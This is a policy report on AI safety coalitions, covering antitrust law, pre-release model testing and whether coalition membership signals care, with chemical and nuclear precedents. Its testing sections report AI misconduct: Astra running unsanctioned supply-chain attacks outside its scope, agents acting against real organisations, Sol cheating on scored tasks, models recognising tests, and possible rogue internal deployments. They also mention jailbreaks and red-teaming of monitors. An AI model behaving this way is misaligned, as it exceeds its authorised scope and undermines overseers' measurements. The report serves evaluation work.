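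| Ask cloud providers to refuse models that the body has not approved | Uncertain to high | They could shut out competitors |
| Hold back new models until a shared date | High | They limit what customers can buy |

An agreement among AI developers to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had agreed not to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers that defended a slowdown on the grounds that racing is unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

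Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October that companies had since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's view is that no waiver is needed. This conflicts with Anthropic's view less than it seems, because OpenAI was defending talks about safety standards, while Amodei also wants limits on the pace of development.

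US antitrust officials have not welcomed an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He thinks such companies want barriers to entry, and Meta and Cohere make the same complaint. Lawmakers have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

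Antitrust officials seem fairly relaxed about joint work on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow it and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". He alluded to a 2014 statement in which his department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, also said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no antitrust exemption.

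Companies still have little written guidance on where the limits are. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central. By September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety.

A coalition could also describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department would state whether it intended to sue. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In November, most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) likewise opposed an exemption but thought that guidance or a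 review letter would help. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name them. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

A favorable letter would not fully protect a coalition, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Customers can still sue a joint research venture registered under the Act, but they can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount.

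A developer that stays out of a coalition can still be sued. The consumers who sued in September named xAI as a defendant, although it was not among the companies planning SAFA. According to Stan, their complaint quotes Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would require a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

SAFA's founders therefore have a legal reason, as well as a political one, to let competitors in. If three market leaders agree among themselves whose models need testing, their agreement looks much more like a cartel than one that any developer can join, that publishes its criteria, and that lets each member choose its own release date.

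## How does a voluntary test before release work, and who can run it?

In a voluntary test before release, a developer lets testers use a model before the public can. The testers give it tasks, score the results and report back to the developer, which alone decides how to respond and whether to release the model. The testers may be the developer's own staff, a rival's staff, an outside organisation or a government institute. All four have tested frontier models.

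### The steps of a test

The developer first chooses which version of the model to hand over. Training often continues until shortly before release, and a copy saved partway through may behave differently from the released model. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how much AI agents can do on their own, reported on its test of the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had provided. Testing the final version gives the best evidence about the product, but testers tend to get it close to launch. An earlier copy gives them more time, but they then rely on the developer to tell them what changed afterwards.

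The developer then grants access, usually through an API, a connection that lets the testers' software send prompts to the model while the model stays on the developer's computers. This protects the model from theft, but the developer could record the questions, which matters if the testers want to reuse them. OpenAI gave METR more access than an ordinary customer gets, including to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Testers can sometimes find remarks there that the prompt may be a test, even when the answer gives no sign of this.

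Next, somebody has to decide whether the safeguards stay on, because the results can differ greatly with and without them. Suppose a model completes 90% of a set of hacking tasks without safeguards and 2% with them. It is dangerous mainly if someone steals it or finds a jailbreak, and a tester who measured only one of the two figures would misjudge it. With a closed model, outsiders can measure both only if the developer cooperates, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a second, "railfree" version of Sol.

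The developer also sets the launch date, which largely determines how long the test can last. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio had four working days with GPT-6 Astra, which was short even by that standard.

Testers also need enough computing power to let the model keep trying. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing power changed both the measured capability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress, according to its published list of studies. On AISI's hardest hacking test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median run of about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A tester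 who stopped every run after ten hours would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

Testers have the most control while they run and score the tasks. They usually repeat each task, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time, and they read the records of its actions to see how it got its result. The developer still has some influence at this stage. For example, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, for outside assessments. This help can make a test more accurate, because a tester who sets a model up badly will underestimate its abilities.

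Developers usually want to see the testers' report before anyone else does. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions as a result of their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

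The developer still decides whether to release the model, whatever the testers find. Under the White House Accord, an independent committee of each company's board should receive the outside evaluators' reports and make sure the company fixes any problems, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. This makes a bad result harder to ignore, but the committee is still part of the company.

Finally, the developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Some evaluators also publish their own reports, but these are less useful to customers if they come out after the model's release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September 2026, but UK AISI did not publish its findings on the model until 28 September, so anyone who adopted Astra in its first three weeks did so without those findings.

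### The developer's own staff

In-house testers know the model best and can use data that no outsider has. For the Astra system card, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside evaluator with only API access could not have run this simulation because it would not have had the tasks.

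OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol, particularly in staying within its authorised scope. It acknowledged that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, limits what such results prove. In its safety overview, OpenAI also called for ways of auditing alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

The weakness of an in-house test is that the same company designs it, chooses which results to emphasise and earns money from the release. Readers can learn a lot from a candid system card, but they cannot easily tell whether a card is candid. NPR found that the cards often give few details about how developers reached their results.

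### A rival developer

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the early summer of 2025, and both published their findings that August. Each ran its internal safety tests through an API, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two models built for longer reasoning, o3 and o4-mini.

Neither company's tests simply favoured its own models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better on many of its measures, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, and so made fewer mistakes than OpenAI's reasoning models, which answered more questions.

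A rival has the skills to test a model and little reason to be lenient. It may also know which faults to look for, since it has found similar ones in its own models. But each company used tests it had developed on its own models, which may have given those models an advantage, so neither could treat the comparison as exact.

The exchange also covered only models that were already on sale. It did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had released by the time the companies published their findings. Testing unreleased models this way would be much harder, because a company would be showing its next product to the competitor most able to copy it and trusting that competitor not to use the findings in its marketing.

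### METR inside Anthropic

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly in testing. It found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. A later model that misbehaved much less might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. More testing time would not settle which. METR wrote that an ordinary test before release cannot tell the two apart, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

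Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October 2026. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with colleagues. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

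Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It thinks evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the access should cover how Anthropic trained a model and how its safeguards work.

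METR also has stronger publishing rights with Anthropic than it had with OpenAI in June. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. This gives Anthropic a reason not to overuse the power.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, and Anthropic is building three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's tier to judge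 what it means that outsiders have evaluated Anthropic.

NDTV also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Evaluators can reduce that fear by guarding information well. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive material to small groups. Developers still take some risk when they give another organisation access to an unreleased model. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

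METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic in public. It reviewed the section on automating AI research in the company's February 2026 risk report, and said it did not think the report adequately supported its own conclusion. Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

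Six people can still examine only a small part of a large company's work. Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks this comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and a process that regulators have refined over decades. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says a team of six would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Other groups also can't repeat METR's work if only METR can see the evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

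Embedded evaluators also study a company's wider defences, where they can find faults that would never appear in a test of a single model. In October 2026, METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

### Government testers

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release to see whether the model would stay within bounds when asked only to complete a hacking exercise. The institute looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. Astra completed such an attack against out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

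AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra harmed nobody. The testers also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, separate programs designed to block this sort of activity. The result therefore describes what Astra attempted without a protection that is normally in place for customers.

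Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, so attacks could be less frequent in a company where somebody answers such requests. But ambiguous instructions cannot explain all of the attacks. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that scope.

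The institute considers simulation awareness the main limitation, since the model may have noticed signs that the environment was artificial and acted differently as a result. A simulation is easier for a model to recognise than a live environment, but it prevents accidents like those in an earlier UK AISI test, where agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI reports that the institute had given the agents live internet access to make the exercise more realistic and had disabled the cyber classifiers. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models.

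UK AISI's finding and OpenAI's claim that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope could both be right, though they seem to conflict. OpenAI simulated everyday work, in which a model seldom has a reason to attack anyone, while UK AISI built a situation in which an attack would help. A model can improve on average but get worse in an unusual setting. A customer who read only the system card would not have learned about the setting in which Astra did worse.

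The institute's newest test, described in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 1 December, measures ability rather than behaviour. It uses a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which the designers built without a deliberate route for an attacker. Both Astra models broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had again disabled the safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the institute's harder tests, that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

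In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. In 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. Other developers may have signed since. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the first result, a November 2024 test of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet run jointly with the British institute. The model completed 90% of non-expert hacking tasks but 36% of apprentice-level ones. Testers also used jailbreaks to get answers that the model's safeguards should have prevented.

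CAISI doesn't always need a developer's agreement to test a model. In July 2026, it joined UK AISI in testing Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which didn't require the developer's permission. They found that it trailed the leading closed US models in hacking.

Outsiders know less about the terms under which the US government tests closed models. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore cannot tell how long officials get with a model or what a developer may refuse.

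### How the four testers compare

The entries below describe the cases above. Another evaluator or government could have very different terms.

| Tester | Access | Expertise | Independence | Secrecy | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff (OpenAI on Astra, 2026) | Widest, including internal tasks | Know the model best | None from the developer | The company chooses what to publish | The company can, but testers may only advise |
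| Rival (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025) | Released models with some safeguards relaxed | High, with tests built on its own models | Separate, but a competitor | Both published, but unreleased models would be harder to share | None |
| Outside group (METR at Anthropic, 2026) | Close to an employee's, without model architecture | Strong on AI agents | Separate non-profit that relies on developers for access | Publishes without a veto, subject to redactions | None |
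| Government (UK AISI on Astra, 2026) | Unreleased model with cyber classifiers off | Strong on hacking, with advice from a security agency | No commercial stake, but depends on developers' cooperation | Publishes selected results, sometimes after release | None |

No tester is best on every criterion. The people with the widest access are the least independent, and outsiders usually get more access only by accepting restrictions on what they publish. METR's terms at Anthropic improve on this, but so far METR is the only evaluator that has them, and only at Anthropic.

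A government has more power than its testing institute. The White House told OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, but CAISI, the US testing institute, has no authority of its own to keep a model off the market.

### One model, three scores

Better access doesn't help much if testers score the same behaviour differently. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, one scoring decision changed the result more than twentyfold.

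METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The test includes over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer and finds the task length at which it reaches 50%.

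Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. It normally counts these attempts as failures, but testers could instead leave them out or count them as successes.

To see why the choice matters, suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves two properly, cheats on six and fails the other two.

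| How testers treat cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 2 of 10, or 20% | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave it out | 2 of 4, or 50% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | 8 of 10, or 80% | More than 270 hours |

If cheating counts as failure, the model in the example succeeds less than half the time on 16-hour tasks, so its time horizon is under 16 hours. Counting cheating as success puts the horizon above 16 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives a horizon of about 16 hours, but this estimate is based on only four tasks. Sol's middle figure has the same weakness, since excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

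METR, an outside evaluator, did not consider any of the three figures from its own test robust. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

A developer that wanted to impress customers would prefer the 270-hour figure, and one that wanted to stay below a danger threshold would prefer 11.3 hours. If the threshold were 40 hours, whether Sol passed would depend on which figure was used, a choice most readers would never notice. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At more than 270 hours, Sol would look far ahead of both.

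UK AISI instead counts a model as cheating if it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. By that definition, every model in its hacking tests cheated at least some of the time. Exploiting a fault that no instruction mentioned would be cheating under METR's definition but might not be under UK AISI's, so the two organisations' cheating rates are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

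Common rules could fix the definition and the scoring before anyone sees a result, and could require testers to publish all three figures and the share of attempts that involved cheating. They would also need to cover the wording of the tasks, because METR thinks it can affect how often a model cheats. The White House Accord has no such rules. It calls for outside evaluation but specifies no single method, though its signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards.

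Even with such rules, Sol's score would have been unreliable because METR's tasks are too short to measure a horizon of 270 hours.

### What a coalition could do better

An evaluation coalition could run the same tests on every member's model and keep the questions secret from all the members. A developer's own staff cannot do this, because they seldom have access to rivals' unreleased models and they know their own questions. But the coalition's testers would know each model less well than the people who built it, so members would still need to run their own tests.

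Coalition staff could also examine an unreleased model without showing it to the developer's competitors. That would remove the main obstacle to holding an exchange like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic before models are released. The staff would have to keep each developer's secrets from the other companies that paid them, and a single leak could end the arrangement.

A coalition would help outside evaluators mainly by getting them better terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that demands more time may lose the work. A coalition could make minimum terms a condition of membership, such as twenty working days, access with safeguards on and off, and the right METR has to publish without a veto. But if members agreed on a weak minimum, developers might stop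 offering anything better, and other evaluators would find it harder to get the arrangement METR has at Anthropic.

A coalition could work across borders more easily than a government and would not depend on one country's budget or politics. But it could not expect the same access to classified knowledge, and the public would have good reason to think it less independent, because the companies it tested would fund it.

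Coalition members would save money by sharing a test like Zero Energy. UK AISI spent five months building it, while the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Engadget. But tests become outdated quickly. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. A coalition would have to keep paying for new tests, so a single round of grants would not be enough.

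Some of these benefits are possible without a coalition. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a shared assessment in early 2026 that included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR organised it and had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A coalition could hold such assessments regularly and require every member to take part, whereas METR has to ask each company again.

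In that assessment, METR also examined the AI agents that the four companies were already using internally. It concluded that these could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning agents that run without the company's permission. METR did not think the agents could have made such deployments very hard to shut down, but expected this to change within months. A developer may use a model internally long before sending a version to outside testers, so a coalition that tested only before release would test too late to address this risk.

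## Does membership show that a developer is careful?

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is weak evidence that a developer is careful. FMF members score higher than other companies in two independent ratings, but both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, and neither shows that joining changed anyone's behaviour. The chemical and nuclear industries have run their own safety bodies for decades, and their record suggests that membership matters less than whether anyone inspects the members and what happens to those that do badly.

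### When joining is informative

Economists call an action a signal if outsiders can learn something from it about a company that they can't observe directly. A signal works only if the action is harder or more expensive for companies that lack the quality being signaled. A ten-year warranty on a washing machine is a good signal of reliability because a maker of unreliable machines would have to pay for far more repairs. Likewise, membership in a safety coalition shows that a developer is careful only if joining is harder or more expensive for careless developers.

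Suppose there are 200 developers. Half are careful and half are careless, and a customer cannot tell which is which.

If joining is easy, perhaps 90 of the careful developers and 60 of the careless ones join. A member then has a 60% chance of being careful (90 out of 150). The customer would have guessed 50% without knowing who belonged, so they learn very little from membership.

Now suppose the coalition inspects applicants, and only 10 careless developers get in. A member is then careful with probability 90%.

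Finally, suppose that half of the careful developers stay out for reasons unrelated to safety. They may distrust the founders, or their government may not let them share information with foreigners. The coalition now has 50 careful members and 10 careless ones, so a member still has an 83% chance of being careful. But 50 of the 140 non-members, or 36%, are now careful, compared with 10% before, so staying out is much weaker evidence of carelessness.

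| | Careful developers that join | Careless developers that join | Chance that a member is careful | Chance that a non-member is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining is easy | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 20% |
| Inspection keeps most careless developers out | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% | 10% |
| Half of the careful ones also stay out | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 83% | 36% |
| Careless developers are keener to join | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 33% | 64% |

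The last row shows adverse selection, in which an organization attracts the companies it least wants as members. Careless developers may want the good reputation that membership brings more than careful ones do, because they have more to hide. In that case, a customer who knew the figures would do better to choose a non-member.

The results also depend on how many developers are careful. If only 40 of the 200 were, a member would have a 69% chance of being careful even with inspection, where 90% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones join.

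Nobody knows the real joining rates for the FMF. Its entry rules mostly require documents and processes that a careless company with a competent policy department could probably produce, so the first row may be closer to the truth than the second. The leading Chinese developers have political reasons to stay out, and others may have commercial ones, so absence alone is weak evidence about how careful a developer is.

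### How FMF members score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most detailed study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. It covers the eight commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024, on subjects such as red-teaming, information sharing, the security of model weights and public reporting. The research team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

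The average company met 53% of the indicators. The six FMF members took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Amazon and Meta, the lowest-scoring members, each scored 66.7%, while IBM, the highest-scoring non-member, scored 53.3%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and more demanding. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It gathered evidence on nine developers from public material and a company survey up to 3 June 2026, and organised it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded each developer in six areas, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

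| Developer | FMF member | White House commitments met (to December 2024) | Safety index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | 83.3% | 2.28 (C) |
| Anthropic | yes | 80.0% | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google | yes | 76.7% | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | yes | 73.3% | not rated |
| Amazon | yes | 66.7% | not rated |
| Meta | yes | 66.7% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Nvidia | no | 50.0% | not rated |
| Z.ai | no | not rated | 0.88 (D-) |
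| Alibaba | no | not rated | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | no | not rated | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | no | not rated | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | no | not rated | 0.33 (F) |
| Average of all rated members | | 74.4% | 2.07 |
| Average of all rated non-members | | 40.7% (ten companies) | 0.64 (five companies) |

Members again score well above non-members, but the best of them got only a C+. The experts thought the developers as a group were doing poorly, so a customer who picks a member is choosing from the better part of a weak group. Members also differ widely. Anthropic's score is twice Meta's, and the gap between them is about three times the gap between Meta and Z.ai, the best non-member.

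The index also provides a partial check on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, whose signatories promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework. Z.ai signed but had still not published one two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute. The FMF members OpenAI, Google and Meta had published theirs, but so had xAI, which is not a member. The institute found that even the published frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

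### Why the gap does not show that membership works

The White House study measures disclosure more than conduct. Wang and colleagues gave a company no credit for anything it did in private, even though most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. The FMF requires its members to publish safety guidelines, so members would tend to score higher than non-members even if all companies behaved equally well in private.

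Some of the points are also easy to earn. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they did not make any. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had few such doubts about what to look for on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero.

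Part of the comparison is circular, because the researchers awarded one of the 30 points largely for belonging to the FMF. Removing that point would narrow the gap between the groups only slightly, from about 34 percentage points to 32, even if all six members and only one other company received it.

A more serious problem is that the non-members are different kinds of company from the members. In the White House study they include Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which mostly sell software rather than build frontier models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the commitments suit such companies poorly. In the safety index, three of the five non-members are Chinese and one is French, so xAI is the only American non-member to compare with the American members. The two ratings have no non-members in common.

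Even a perfect match between membership and safety scores would not show whether members were careful before they joined or became so afterwards. The FMF admits companies that already have a record on safety, so its members should score higher on the day they join. The forum may then help them improve. Wang and colleagues note that its technical reports aim partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. But a single score taken after everyone has joined cannot separate the two effects.

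Amazon and Meta joined ten months after the founders, which made a better test possible. Researchers could have scored both companies in April 2024 and again a year later, alongside similar companies that stayed out, and compared the changes. Neither rating includes this comparison.

A developer's rank in the index can change while its FMF membership status stays the same. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though Meta was in the FMF the whole time and xAI was outside it.

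### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers have studied this question much more thoroughly in the chemical industry, where the government collects figures on what each factory releases. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation.

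All of the association's members had to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise, but not what results they had to achieve. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose how much and how fast. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but had never done so for failing to meet the codes.

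In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested two predictions. One was that meetings, peer pressure and shared know-how would improve members even without penalties. The other was that companies would use membership as a "smoke screen". If every company follows the same code on paper, outsiders find it harder to tell good performers from bad ones, and a company that has an accident can say it followed accepted practice.

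The study used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, 130 of which took part in the programme in 1990. It added up each facility's toxic releases, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared the total with an estimate of what a facility of that size making that product would normally release. If a paint factory's expected total was 100 and its actual total was 130, it counted as dirty for its type.

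Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. This is adverse selection, as in the last row of the table above, although King and Lenox found no sign that it got worse over time. Large companies, well-known ones and those that made little besides chemicals were also more likely to be members, the last because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Members did not improve faster than non-members afterwards either. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, by 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation among companies was 0.8. King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as more honest reporting. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This estimate relies only on the few companies that joined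 or left during the period, so the method has little statistical power. Together, the results seem to provide no evidence that the programme sped up its members' clean-up, and only weak evidence that it slowed it down.

Non-members cleaned up faster after 1990 than before, while members carried on at about their old rate. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen great progress and might well have credited Responsible Care, because toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half across the industry. One explanation King and Lenox offer for non-members' faster progress is that the programme turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Longer safety frameworks at FMF members could be misleading in the same way if developers elsewhere were also writing longer ones.

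The study covers only one programme and one kind of harm, and its models explain very little of the variation between companies. Members may also have looked dirtier because they counted their emissions more carefully. By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

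### Inspections in the nuclear industry

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of the institute, describes a surprising success for self-regulation. The title comes from the chief executive of Detroit Edison, who told his peers that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants.

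INPO's inspections of its members each take five to six weeks, including two weeks of preparation and two on site, according to a report on offshore drilling quoted by NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a nuclear industry blog. By 2010, INPO had carried out more than 1,200 of these inspections, or about 16 at each plant.

INPO also ranks its members. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote an executive interviewed by Rees who called the ranking at INPO's annual meeting "management by embarrassment". The executive said the institute's president showed the chief executives a slide naming the companies with the best rating, then the next best, and so on down to those rated four or five, whose problems the whole room discussed.

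The institute's response to problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how far it would go. INPO found that managers there were not enforcing its standards, and a year later found serious problems again. Its president wrote a stern letter to the owner's chief executive and met him privately, but the next evaluation was also bad. INPO then set up a panel of industry figures, whose harsh verdict led the owner's board to retire the company's top managers early. Their successors carried out the reforms.

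Every US nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so membership did not show which ones were careful. INPO's ratings were more informative, but the public never saw them. At first, INPO sent its reports to the whole industry, but Rees found their wording very restrained because the utilities were nervous about how the reports could hurt them. Inspectors became more candid once the reports went only to the plant's owner. An AI coalition would also have to choose between keeping frank criticism private and publishing a version its members have watered down.

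Some outsiders did learn the ratings. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the ratings affected what a company paid the industry's collective insurer. King and Lenox say that INPO twice showed an assessment to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and that in one case the NRC ordered a plant to shut down.

People disagree about how much these penalties mattered. Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's effectiveness to chief executives' involvement and tough private reviews, not to federal authority and costly penalties. Rees thought the NRC helped as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Both could be right, since an executive may find a low grade more embarrassing when a federal agency can close the plant. INPO has never operated without the NRC, so how well it would work alone is unknown.

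Safety did improve, with unplanned outages becoming rarer after 1979. They fell most at the plants that had been the worst, where peer pressure ought to help most. But there was no group of non-members for comparison, and Taylor and Wolak list several other causes. Fewer and more experienced companies took over the plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping them running.

### Which of these conditions exist in AI?

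In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King later wrote that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. INPO had most of these features. The FMF looks much more like Responsible Care, which had very few of them in the 1990s.

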